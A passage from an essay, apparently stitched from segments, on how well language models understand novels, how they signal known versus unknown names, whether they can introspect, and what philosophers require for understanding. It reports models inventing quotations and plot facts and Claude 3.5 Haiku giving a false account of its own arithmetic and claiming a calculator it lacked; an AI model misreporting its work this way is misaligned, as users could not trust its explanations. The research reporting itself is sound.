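or 58.8% of pairs, 3 points above its actual score. All six commercial models fell short of the prediction in this way. The likely reason is that a model that can't settle a question often gives the same verdict on both claims and gets exactly one of them right.

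A model can get a character's beliefs wrong by relying on facts revealed later in the novel. GPT-4o, for example, rejected the true claim that Wyatt apologises because he thinks McTavish wrote the review, partly on the grounds that somebody else turns out to be responsible.

### Errors of detail and errors about the whole book

For 121 of the pairs, readers marked how much of the book a person needs to judge the claims. Nearly half required the whole book. In Kristen Perrin's *How to Solve Your Own Murder*, for example, Emily is pregnant in 1966 and the father could be either of two men. The answer comes only in the present-day part of the story, when one of them tells a young woman that he is her grandfather. Gemini 1.5 Pro's response was that the father's identity is never revealed.

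Karpinska and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4o only the 50 excerpts whose words best matched the claim, on average 17% of the book.

| Evidence needed | Share of pairs | Six commercial models, whole book | GPT-4o, 50 excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4% | 59.8% | 73.3% |
| A longer passage | 39.7% | 47.6% | 45.8% |
| The whole book | 47.9% | 41.6% | 41.4% |

The last two columns aren't directly comparable, since GPT-4o was better overall than the average of the six models, and the first row has only 15 pairs. Still, the models did much better when the answer was in one place. Even then, they missed about 40% of the pairs. Models of that period scored close to 100% on tests of finding an unrelated sentence hidden in a long document, but such a sentence stands out more than a detail of the plot does.

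Some of these errors come from the amount of text. Four of the books were collections of short stories, so the researchers could ask about one story with or without the rest of the collection in the prompt. Adding the other stories lowered Claude 3 Opus's pair score by as much as 44.5 percentage points but hardly affected the Gemini models. A model that had formed a stable representation of one story shouldn't score so much lower when the prompt also contains unrelated stories.

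### Genre conventions and copied sentences

A model that knew only a book's genre could still write a passable summary. "A woman returns to her home town and uncovers a family secret" is true of many thrillers. FABLES would count such claims as faithful, so its scoring favours vague summaries to some extent. Readers called 38.5% of the summaries by GPT-3.5 and Mixtral vague or generic, but none of Claude's.

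Some of the errors look as if the model filled a gap with a common plot convention. One summary said that Roman Kitt's father was pressing him to join the family business, but in the novel the father bribes people to get Roman the job he wants. Another had a dead writer's mother confront the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript, a scene that isn't in the book. Kim and colleagues didn't test where these inventions came from.

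In a test of whether a model can recognise true claims without the book, GPT-4 Turbo judged 723 claims about seven novels. Its F1 score was 0.31 for faithful claims and 0.17 for unfaithful ones, compared with 0.96 and 0.58 for Claude 3 Opus with the book. The 0.31 implies that GPT-4 Turbo accepted only about a fifth of the 654 faithful claims. It probably rejected whatever it couldn't confirm, so the low score doesn't show how well it could have guessed from the genre.

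NoCha makes guessing harder. A fantasy mystery could plausibly include either version of the claim about Nusis, so knowing the genre gives little reason to prefer one. General knowledge still seems to help with some books. The six commercial models judged 56.4% of pairs correctly for historical fiction, 46.8% for contemporary fiction and 38.8% for fantasy and other speculative fiction. This is probably because a model can use what it knows about the real world when a novel is set there, but has to learn the rules of an invented world from the prompt. The speculative novels were also longer on average, but length can't explain why historical novels were easier than contemporary ones, which were shorter.

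Copying prominent sentences is the other cheap method. It could produce many of the claims in a summary, but it can't decide between two versions of a claim when the evidence is spread across the book. When GPT-4o had only the five excerpts that best matched a claim, it judged 28.2% of pairs correctly, close to chance. It was again inclined to say "false" without evidence, which accounts for some of the drop. But its score rose to 44.1% with 25 excerpts, 49.7% with 50 and 55.8% with the whole book, so it was evidently using more than a few sentences that shared words with the claim. (The whole-book score leaves out books too long for GPT-4o. On pairs that the commercial models had in common, the gap between 50 excerpts and the whole book was slightly wider, at 51.0% against 58.2%.)

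The models sometimes gave faulty explanations for correct judgements, which is a further reason for caution. Three of the researchers checked the explanations for correct judgements about books they knew. Claude 3 Opus's explanation contained an error in 16.9% of these cases, GPT-4o's in 21.7% and Gemini 1.5 Flash's in 65.9%. For example, GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim that Levi helped Grace to dispose of a body, since it was Levi's brother, but supported its answer with an invented quotation about the brother choking her.

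Shared wording also matters outside fiction. *NoLiMa*, a test from 2025, hides a fact in a long text and asks about it in words that overlap with it as little as possible. The 13 models tested did well on short texts, but accuracy fell substantially as texts grew longer. Summarising a novel requires many connections that don't depend on shared wording, because novelists often show that a character is jealous or afraid without using the word.

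### Where newer models stand

The models in FABLES and NoCha are all from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones do much better on some tests of long fiction. One of these tests, Fiction.liveBench, uses stories from a website where amateur writers share their work. According to Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, the questions require a model to follow what characters think and the order of events, and to infer what the story only implies. Each story comes in several lengths, all with the same key details, which separates the effect of length from the difficulty of the question. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near perfect performance on long context benchmark* reports that o3 answered every question correctly at 128,000 tokens, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%.

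That is a large improvement, but the test has only 36 questions about 30 stories. The stories are also on a public website, so some may have been in the models' training text.

Other results from 2026 are less favourable. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven leading models could report a novel's plot, describe its fictional world and say how much time passes in the story. None kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, about half the length of a typical novel in NoCha. This doesn't necessarily conflict with o3's perfect score, because a question about a story often depends on a few connected events, while an account of the plot or the time elapsed depends on nearly every chapter.

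*Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed comparison with human summaries. The researchers took nine models' summaries of 150 novels, along with the novels' plot summaries on Wikipedia, and matched each sentence to the chapters it describes. The novels are old and out of copyright, so they were probably in the models' training data. To measure the effect of having the text, the researchers gave each model the full novel in some prompts and only the title and author in others.

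| | Chapters the summary skips | Sentences that match no chapter |
|---|---|---|
| People, on Wikipedia | 22% | 9% |
| Models with the full text | 27% | 5–7% |
| Models with only the title | 42% | 23–24% |

So the models did use the text they were given. GPT 5.4, one of the strongest models in the study, skipped 17% of chapters on average across all the prompts, fewer than the human writers did. A model did the matching and made some mistakes, so small differences in these figures mean little.

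With the full text, however, the models concentrated more on the end of the book than people did. The human summaries covered the parts of a novel fairly evenly, while GPT 5.4's drew noticeably more on the last part. Claude 3 Opus showed the same bias in FABLES two years earlier. Endings matter in a novel, but the bias was weaker when the models wrote from the title alone, so it seems to come from how they process a long text rather than from a judgement about which events are important.

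Hicke and colleagues looked for a cause of the errors by examining the attention of a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as it summarised four novels. For each summary sentence, they checked whether the chapter that received the most attention was one the sentence described. With the two prompts they tried, the chapter matched for 86% and 95% of sentences about *Carmilla* (17 chapters in their edition), but only 25% and 33% of sentences about *Rookwood* (51 chapters). The study doesn't establish that these mismatches cause the errors, but the pattern resembles Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that, in much shorter texts, models had trouble locating items in the middle of a long list.

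Checking summaries automatically is still difficult. In FABLES, Claude 3 Opus with the whole book was the best automatic checker, but it was unreliable at finding unfaithful claims. *LongNovel* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on this task, using Chinese and English fiction passages of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Half of its 600 summaries contain errors of eight kinds, such as a reversed cause or an invented event, and the study describes the task as still challenging. In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) use longer texts, with questions about English novels that average over 250,000 tokens. They wrote the questions using sources such as Wikipedia pages, so many of these novels can't count as unseen.

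It is hard to keep test books out of a model's training data. *∞Bench* (2024) tried to disguise well-known novels by replacing the main characters' names, but when Karpinska and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from the altered books, it recognised the originals and identified the changes. New novels avoid this problem only temporarily. NoCha's newest books came out in 2024, so a model trained in 2026 may have been trained on them or on reviews of them. Testing a current model in the same way would require novels published after its training ended and people who had already read them.

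## What a model can tell about its own knowledge

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which party an invented senator, Delwyn Harcastle of Nebraska, belongs to. The model can reply that it knows of no such senator, or describe Harcastle as a Republican with a law degree and a seat on the agriculture committee. Word patterns favour the second reply, since most of Nebraska's recent senators have been Republicans and articles about senators often mention committees. To give the first reply, the model has to distinguish names it can recall facts about from names it can't. This distinction is information about the model's own knowledge, and researchers have looked for it in models' activations.

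### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues studied Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They had the model complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from an online database, such as who directed *12 Angry Men*. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. These labels are rough, because a model can guess a fact correctly, or miss the few facts tested but know others.

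The researchers then searched for features with sparse autoencoders, the method that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature. They recorded which features were active at the last token of each name and gave every feature a score:

separation = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

A feature that was active on 85% of the unknown players and 5% of the known ones would score 0.80 for players. To avoid features that worked only for sport or only for films, the researchers chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types was highest. They found a feature for known names the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

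The best features were in the middle layers. One responded to known names, such as Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and the other to unknown names, such as "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the unknown-name feature was active more often on these songs and the known-name feature less often. They didn't test politicians, but a feature that works for both cities and songs might well work for politicians too.

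Ferrando and colleagues next changed the features in Gemma's chat version, which Google had trained to decline some questions. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined almost every question, whatever the type of entity. When they changed the weights to stop every layer from writing to that feature's direction, the model declined far fewer questions than usual. For comparison, they also strengthened ten randomly chosen features.

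Steering could also make the model wrong about what it knew. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it decline to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it normally declined to discuss. On average, though, the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, and all the effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

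These features also affected factual recall. The attention heads that fetch facts about a name attend more strongly to it when the name is known. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced that attention even for known names.

The model did worse when the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew a particular film or player. It leaned toward "yes" even for ones it didn't know, and steering changed its answers only a little. On this prompt, the feature was a better guide to the model's knowledge than the model's own answer.

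### Declining by default

Lindsey and colleagues studied the same decision in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the attribution graphs that had shown the steps from Dallas to Austin. They gave it the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it continued with pickleball. When they asked about Batkin in a chat format, it produced an apology for being unable to find a record of a sports figure with that name.

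In the chat, a group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. Features that respond to almost any chat activated this group, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened it. With Michael Jordan in the question, another group of features took over:

chat format → "can't answer"

unfamiliar name → "can't answer"

familiar name → "known answer" → suppresses "can't answer"

So Haiku seems to decline by default in a chat, and recognising a name switches the default off. To check this, the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin. Haiku then named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

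Activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and most of the effects required setting the features far above their normal values. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

### A familiar name with missing facts

Recognising a person's name is different from knowing the answer to a question about them. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on their team, Haiku said it couldn't name one with confidence.

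The graphs suggest that Haiku gave a false answer for the more famous name because Karpathy's name weakly activated several of the "known answer" features, which suppressed the model's default of declining to answer. Once Haiku had started to answer, it could do no better than name a plausible paper. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, Haiku declined.

A question about a state legislator who has been in the news a few times could cause the same error. The model might recognise her name, fail to recall how she voted on a particular bill, and report the vote one would expect from her party. An unknown name would be safer, because it would leave the default in place.

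How often a model invents answers also depends on how readily it declines. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, sorts answers about an entity into ones that match the facts, ones that are invented and refusals. In this test, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both matched the facts 38.8% of the time, but Llama invented 30.0% of its answers and Gemma 58.7%. By subtraction, Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma under 3%. Declining often has a drawback too, since Claude Sonnet 4 left nearly half of the questions unanswered. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which asks models about people, found a similar split between models that often decline and "fluent hallucinators" that always produce a confident biography.

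### Do models normally rely on these signals?

Several groups have looked for such signals in other open models. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested twelve models on 1,200 Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians and 240 invented ones. Probes on the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, separated real names from invented ones in all four model families. The invented names had about as many tokens as the real ones, so the probes couldn't separate them by length.

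In models with extra training on Polish text, the signal also rose with the number of people who read the entity's Wikipedia page. The average correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.57, compared with at most 0.11 in the other models. One of the Polish models answered correctly 6% of the time for the least-read tenth of entities and 68% of the time for the most-read tenth. So familiarity can be a matter of degree, and it depends on the text a model was trained on. A Polish deputy minister might be familiar to one model and almost unknown to another of the same size.

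Brzezinka then added a familiarity direction to one layer of Gemma 4 12B, the only one of the twelve models that declined questions without being prompted to. Pushing the activations toward "unfamiliar" raised refusals for well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and pushing them the other way lowered refusals for unknown entities from 73% to 0%. Qwen3-14B answered questions about obscure Polish entities confidently and usually wrongly, even though its activations distinguished real names from invented ones.

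As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, such strong pushes don't show how much the signals matter in ordinary answers. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on the two features from Ferrando and colleagues' study. They took the value that a feature had on an unknown name, inserted it into a matching question about a known name, and calculated:

share transferred = (refusals after the swap − refusals for known names) ÷ (refusals for unknown names − refusals for known names)

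For example, if the model declines 10% of questions about known names and 70% about unknown ones, the difference is 60 percentage points. If the swap raises the rate for known names to 16%, it transfers 6 of those 60 points, or 10%. A feature that fully accounted for the difference would transfer 100%.

Che and Li reproduced the strong steering effects, but natural values of either feature transferred only a small fraction of the difference. The same test did detect an effect at natural values for a separate direction that controls refusals of instructions, so it can detect such effects. Earlier experiments had found that rare names cause errors. To try to reduce these errors, Che and Li took the known-name feature's value for an entity's common name and inserted it into a question that used a rare alias. This didn't restore the accuracy that the common name gave.

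Single features may be too narrow. Che and Li also tested the difference between a model's average states for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1, inserting this difference affected refusals strongly and removing it affected them weakly, while in Gemma 2 removing it had more effect than inserting it. Removal may have a weak effect only because the model also has the information elsewhere, as with France. There is good evidence that models have information about which names they know, but these two features probably don't determine by themselves whether Gemma declines.

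Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the moment just before a model starts its reply. For ten open models, they compared the scores of two tokens:

margin = highest score of a token that begins an answer − highest score of a token that begins a refusal

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. In one example, a model had a margin of 3.25 on a question with no definite answer, so the answering token was about 26 times as likely as the refusing one. The sign of the margin matched what the models did next in 97.6% of cases.

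The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, but it was still positive for 27% of them. The parts of the network that promote answering tended to act early, while those that promote declining tended to act later and were often too weak to reverse the result. The order is nearly the opposite in Haiku, where the default is to decline. The two studies used different models, methods and questions. Nguyen and colleagues' unanswerable questions included some that nobody can answer and others about passages that lacked the answer. Models may not all share a single mechanism.

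### Asking a model how it works

People also ask models whether they understand what they write. One model might reply that it understands *Pride and Prejudice*, and another that it only predicts likely words. Either reply is weak evidence unless it depends on what happened inside the model.

Lindsey and colleagues found a clear case in which a model's explanation didn't match its computation. They asked Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. Inside the model, one route estimated that the sum was near 92, and another computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Haiku described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

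According to the researchers, the model learned to do sums because training rewarded right answers, but it learned to describe how it does them by imitating explanations in its training text. In another case, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator to find a cosine, although it had none. By the same reasoning, a model's statement that it worked out a senator's position from her votes may only imitate the explanation a political journalist would give.

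### Noticing an inserted concept

To test whether models can ever report their internal states, a researcher needs to know what those states are. Jack Lindsey, who led the Haiku study, solved this problem by inserting them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires four things of a genuine report:

- It is accurate.
- It would change if the internal state changed.
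- The model didn't work it out by reading its own earlier output.
- The model registered the state as its own before putting it into words, so the report isn't just an urge to say a particular word.

Lindsey recorded a model's activations for the request "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "dust", then subtracted the average for other words to get a list of numbers representing dust. He told the model that a researcher might insert a thought into its activations, asked whether it noticed anything, and added these numbers to its activations while it replied. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before mentioning the word, then named the right concept in a coherent reply.

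Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an insertion, none of Anthropic's released models claimed to notice one. Inserting a concept might have made Opus more likely to say "yes" to anything, so Lindsey also asked unrelated questions to which it normally answered "no". The insertions didn't increase the number of yeses. When he inserted random numbers instead of a concept, he needed a much higher strength, and even then Opus noticed the insertion in only 9 of 100 trials.

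Most trials still failed. In one, the inserted concept was "ocean", and the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had affected the reply without the model reporting it. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept. Successful replies often also described how the thought felt, but the experiment can't show whether those descriptions were true.

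In another test, closer to ordinary use, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model usually called the word an accident. But if he had also inserted the concept of bread into the model's activations before that point, it tended to accept the word as intended. The model seemed to check its earlier internal state and not just the text.

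Other researchers have found similar abilities in open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) replicates the main finding in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. But the results depend on the prompt. Adding a document about introspection helped a larger Qwen model but cut the accuracy of Llama 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%.

These abilities are real but limited. A model that detects an inserted concept one time in five may still be unable to report how it recalled Merkel's party. Anthropic's workspace research found that only a small part of a model's activations is in a form the model can readily put into words, which may be why.

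### How training changes what models say about themselves

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compares Gemma 3 27B before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. It also tests a version from which the researchers removed a direction linked to refusals. The researchers suspected that assistant training teaches models to deny having thoughts, which would hide some of what the models can detect.

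| Version of Gemma 3 | Reports a concept when there is one | Reports one when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Raw model | About 40% | 42.3% |
| Assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
| Assistant without the refusal direction | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The raw model couldn't tell whether a concept had been inserted, so its many correct reports aren't evidence that it detected anything. The assistant could tell, but rarely said so. Removing the refusal direction made it report far more of the inserted concepts, though it also raised some false alarms. It named the concept correctly in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. Training the model on replies that affirmed having thoughts and internal states had a similar effect on detection.

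In a different model, OLMo, the researchers could test each stage of training. The ability first appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of replies, one better and one worse. Training it to imitate good replies didn't produce the ability. Assistant training therefore seems both to create the ability and to make the model less likely to show it. A trained model's denial that it has internal states worth reporting is weak evidence, and so is a claim to have them without a test like Lindsey's.

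Developers also train models to admit ignorance. Google's technical report on Gemma 2, which Ferrando and colleagues quote, mentions training data that encourages refusals to reduce invented answers. Llama 3.1's developers have documented similar training. Saying "I don't know" is therefore partly a trained habit, and giving the model a different role can change when it says this. An informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes telling Haiku that it was a preschool student and asking for the square root of 27. Haiku said it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. Without the role instruction, it correctly answered 3√3.

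The same note describes a feature that responds to children speaking. When asked its age, Haiku normally replied that it was an AI made by Anthropic. When the researchers strengthened the feature, Haiku replied that it was five years old. The usual answer is true, but Haiku may give it because it was trained to, without examining itself. Lindsey makes the same point about a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model".

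"I just predict words" has the same problem. It correctly describes the model's output but leaves open whether the model represents Merkel while choosing the words, and the model could have copied the sentence from an article about AI. The model could also output "I understand" without checking whether it does. It would be more accurate for the model to reply that it produces text one token at a time, that researchers have found internal states that stand for some people and places, and that it can't reliably observe how it reached a particular answer.

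A model should be similarly careful about Senator Harcastle. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models behave much the same way when asked about things that don't exist as about rare real ones. A model can accurately say that it doesn't recall a senator of that name, but it usually can't tell from this alone that there has never been one.

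## What philosophers require for understanding

A model's claim to understand *Pride and Prejudice* is weak evidence that it does, so settling the question means deciding what understanding requires and checking whether models have it. Philosophers disagree about the requirements. Some require contact with the world that the words describe. Others look for a grasp of how facts fit together, the ability to apply a concept correctly, or internal states that can be right or wrong about something. A model could meet one of these standards and fail another.

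### The octopus and the Chinese room

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that understanding words requires connecting them to the world. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and becomes good at predicting which signals follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. It manages small talk, and when the islander describes a new coconut catapult, it can send vague praise because similar messages got similar replies before. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with the things they refer to.

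Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as the pairing of expressions in a language with what speakers use them to get across, and understanding as recovering what the speaker meant. They argue that a model trained only on text can't learn these pairings because text contains only the expressions. In the same way, an English speaker couldn't learn French from a phrase book without its English column.

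The "stochastic parrots" paper, which Bender wrote with Timnit Gebru and others in 2021, made the same charge against large language models. It says they stitch words together according to how words usually combine, while readers supply the meaning. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that the label may suit models with only basic training but not newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and use them to improve their answers. However, it does not claim that reasoning models have everything that human reasoning involves.

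The philosopher John Searle made a more sweeping argument in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass him stories in Chinese and questions about them, and he follows the rules to produce answers that a native speaker might give. Searle was responding to programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man gets a burnt hamburger at a restaurant and storms out without paying, and the program has to say whether he ate it. According to Searle, the man with the rulebook understands neither the stories nor his answers, and a computer running the same rules doesn't either.

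One reply is that the man is only a part, and the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand a word. Others suggested giving the computer a camera and a body, but Searle thought the camera's signals would just be more symbols. His argument goes further than Bender and Koller's, since it would apply even to a robot that had met Merkel. It also makes experiments on a model's activations irrelevant, because an internal state for Merkel would be another symbol. A common objection is that a single neuron doesn't understand anything either, but brains do. Searle replied that brains have causal powers that programs lack, but he didn't say precisely what these powers are.

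Another kind of reply starts from how people use words. Ludwig Wittgenstein held that in many cases the meaning of a word is its use in the language. On a related view, knowing what "bachelor" means is largely knowing that bachelors are unmarried men. Beckmann and Queloz note that several philosophers have found this approach well suited to language models. Someone who can infer that a chancellor heads a government, needs support in parliament and can lose office knows much of what "chancellor" means, and a model can learn all of this from text.

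The octopus would also do better if it had read as much as a language model has. Many people have written about bears and sharpened sticks, and current models can give sensible advice about both. Bender and Koller could still say that the model is passing on other people's understanding. But they could no longer distinguish the octopus from someone who understands by its failure to help the islander, which is what makes the story persuasive.

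In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly objects to drawing conclusions about a finished system from its training method, as people often do. "Pattern matching" describes what training rewards but explains almost nothing about how the trained model works. Kelly compares using the phrase to describing a river as "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain why the river carved one valley and not another.

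Kelly doesn't conclude that models understand, because a model may have an internal representation of space without understanding it. Kelly also argues that training keeps the statistical structure of text but loses the links between particular statements and the evidence for them. A historian who gives the date of a cabinet meeting can point to the minutes, whereas a model can write a correctly formatted footnote to a source that doesn't exist.

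### Leaders nobody has met and people who don't exist

If understanding a leader required direct contact, almost nobody would understand one. Most people who talk about Angela Merkel have never met her, and nobody alive has met Abraham Lincoln.

Saul Kripke explained in 1970 how people can refer to someone they have never met. Parents name a child, and the name passes from speaker to speaker. A person at the end of the chain still refers to that child, even if most of what he believes about her is false. Hilary Putnam made a similar point about ordinary nouns. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms, because other people in his community could tell them apart. A model trained on newspapers seems to be at the end of the same chain as the people who read them.

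This has two difficulties. Kripke thought that each speaker in the chain must intend to use the name for the same person as before, and it is unclear whether a model intends anything. Referring to someone also requires much less than understanding. Someone who overhears the name "Merkel" on a bus and asks who that is has referred to her while knowing nothing about her.

Bender and Koller can also argue that a newspaper reader's contact with Merkel is indirect but real. The reader has met other people, had bosses and perhaps voted, so she can connect words such as "leader" and "defeat" to her own experience. A model trained only on text has no such experience. Many models now train on images too, which gives them more than the octopus had, but a photograph of a chancellor shows little about what losing power is like.

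Unlike a political leader, Elizabeth Bennet exists only in words, so a model with the whole of *Pride and Prejudice* in its prompt has all the evidence about her that a person has. Contact with the world can matter only for understanding the words that describe her. When Elizabeth walks three miles across muddy fields to see her sick sister, a reader knows from experience what wet mud feels like and can guess that the fashionable women at the house will disapprove of her dirty petticoat. A model can't learn the feeling of mud from other texts, but it can learn about the disapproval, which matters far more for a good summary.

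Abstract words are a harder case. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) finds that models anchor the meaning of abstract concepts differently from people, although the models' internal structure is sometimes closer to the human pattern than their answers are. According to one theory in psychology, understanding a concept requires the ability to simulate physical experiences internally. The paper leaves open whether models have this ability or could acquire it. If the theory is right, a model might trace every effect of Darcy's pride on the plot and still lack part of what a reader means by "pride".

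### Seeing how the facts connect

Someone could memorise the dates of all Merkel's governments without understanding her career. The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig describes understanding as grasping the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information. Stephen Grimm similarly describes it as seeing how the parts of something fit together. A person who understands Merkel's career in this sense can explain why she governed with her main rivals for 12 of her 16 years, and say what might have happened if they had refused to join her.

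This standard is easier to test than contact with the world, because connections can show up in a model's activations. Beckmann and Queloz divide it into three tiers. They apply them to landmarks, board games and arithmetic, but the tiers also fit leaders and novels:

| Tier | What the model connects | A leader | A novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Different descriptions of one thing | "Merkel" and "Germany's first woman chancellor" | "Lizzy" and "Mr Bennet's second daughter" |
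| State of the world | Separate facts, including facts that change | Her party and office, and who succeeded her | Who has proposed to whom, and what Elizabeth knows so far |
| Principles | Many facts, through one rule that explains them | A chancellor needs support in parliament, which explains her coalitions | Women with little money depend on marriage, which explains why Charlotte accepts Mr Collins |

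Beckmann and Queloz's clearest example of a principle comes from a very small model. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained it to add numbers that wrap round at 113, as hours wrap round at 12 on a clock. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which wraps round to 13. At first the model memorised the sums in its training data and got new ones wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

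The researchers found that the model had learned to treat each number as an angle and to add numbers by combining rotations. For the sum a + b, it scored each possible answer c roughly like this:

score(c) = sum over several k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113)

The correct answer gets the highest possible value, 1, for every k. When k = 1, the number next to it gets 0.998, which is hard to tell apart from 1, but when k = 40 it gets about −0.61. The model combined five values of k, so only the correct answer scored well on all of them. Training also penalised large weights, which favoured one compact rule over a long list of memorised sums.

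Birthplaces follow no such rule. Politics and fiction have regularities, but with many exceptions. It would be much harder to show that a model uses a principle about coalitions than one about rotations. Most of the worked-out mechanisms that Beckmann and Queloz describe come from arithmetic, games and the handling of text.

Beckmann and Queloz themselves raise the main objection to crediting models with this kind of understanding. A model has many mechanisms working at once, and a poor one can override a good one. They cite studies in which researchers found a mechanism for judging whether an argument is logically valid, but the models were still less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises were absurd, such as "All vegetations are institutions." Similarly, a model might have learned why chancellors need coalition partners and still answer with a phrase that newspapers often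 use about Merkel.

People take shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can override them and look for a few principles that explain many facts, whereas models show little sign of such central control. A model's correct answers therefore deserve less trust than the same answers from a person.

A 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues separated weights that matter for many kinds of input from weights that matter for only a few. When the researchers removed the specialised weights, the model became much worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory, but it could still largely reason logically and answer questions about a passage in the prompt. So a model may use partly different weights to recall a fact about Merkel than to follow a new novel, and it could understand one better than the other.

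Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer proposed in 2023 that researchers should study different kinds of understanding instead of applying a single human standard. People understand mainly through concepts and compact explanations, while a model may exploit correlations across more text than anyone could read. This would explain how a model can know a lot about Austen and still misjudge what one of her characters would do. The danger is that researchers could credit every successful program with its own kind of understanding, so that no such program would count as lacking it. The three tiers partly avoid this, because each requires a particular kind of mechanism, and researchers can check whether a model has it.

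### Defining a concept and using it

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth turns down Mr Collins, and he assumes she is only pretending. Accismus is the literary term for pretending to refuse something one wants. A student who understands the term can define it and can also see that Mr Collins is wrong to treat Elizabeth's refusal as an example.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested models on 32 concepts, including accismus. The title refers to Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. The researchers argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions can reveal the mistake.

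They treat a person's or model's interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that gives 1 to every valid use and 0 to every invalid one, with *f\** as the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every interpretation that a human might have,

f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S implies f = f\*

A person who gets these questions right must understand the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets them right but misinterprets the concept elsewhere. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an alternating rhyme scheme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and afterwards recognised that it didn't rhyme.

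The study covered 12 literary devices, nine concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked the models to say whether an example fitted the concept, to write an example under certain constraints, and to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. Guessing would be right half the time on the first task, so the researchers doubled its error rates to make a score of 1 mean no better than chance. The table shows the published rates without the doubling, averaged across the seven models for each field.

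| Errors after a correct definition | Judging examples | Writing examples | Editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary devices | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models' judgements about literary devices were about halfway between chance and a perfect score. Most of the examples can't have been in their training data, because the researchers wrote some themselves and took others from recent poetry competitions. But the models may have failed for reasons other than misunderstanding. Four of the 12 devices, including the haiku, depend on syllables, stress or rhyme, and models process tokens rather than sounds. The writing task also added unrelated conditions, such as using dialogue and including the word "gravity", so some failures may not have involved the device.

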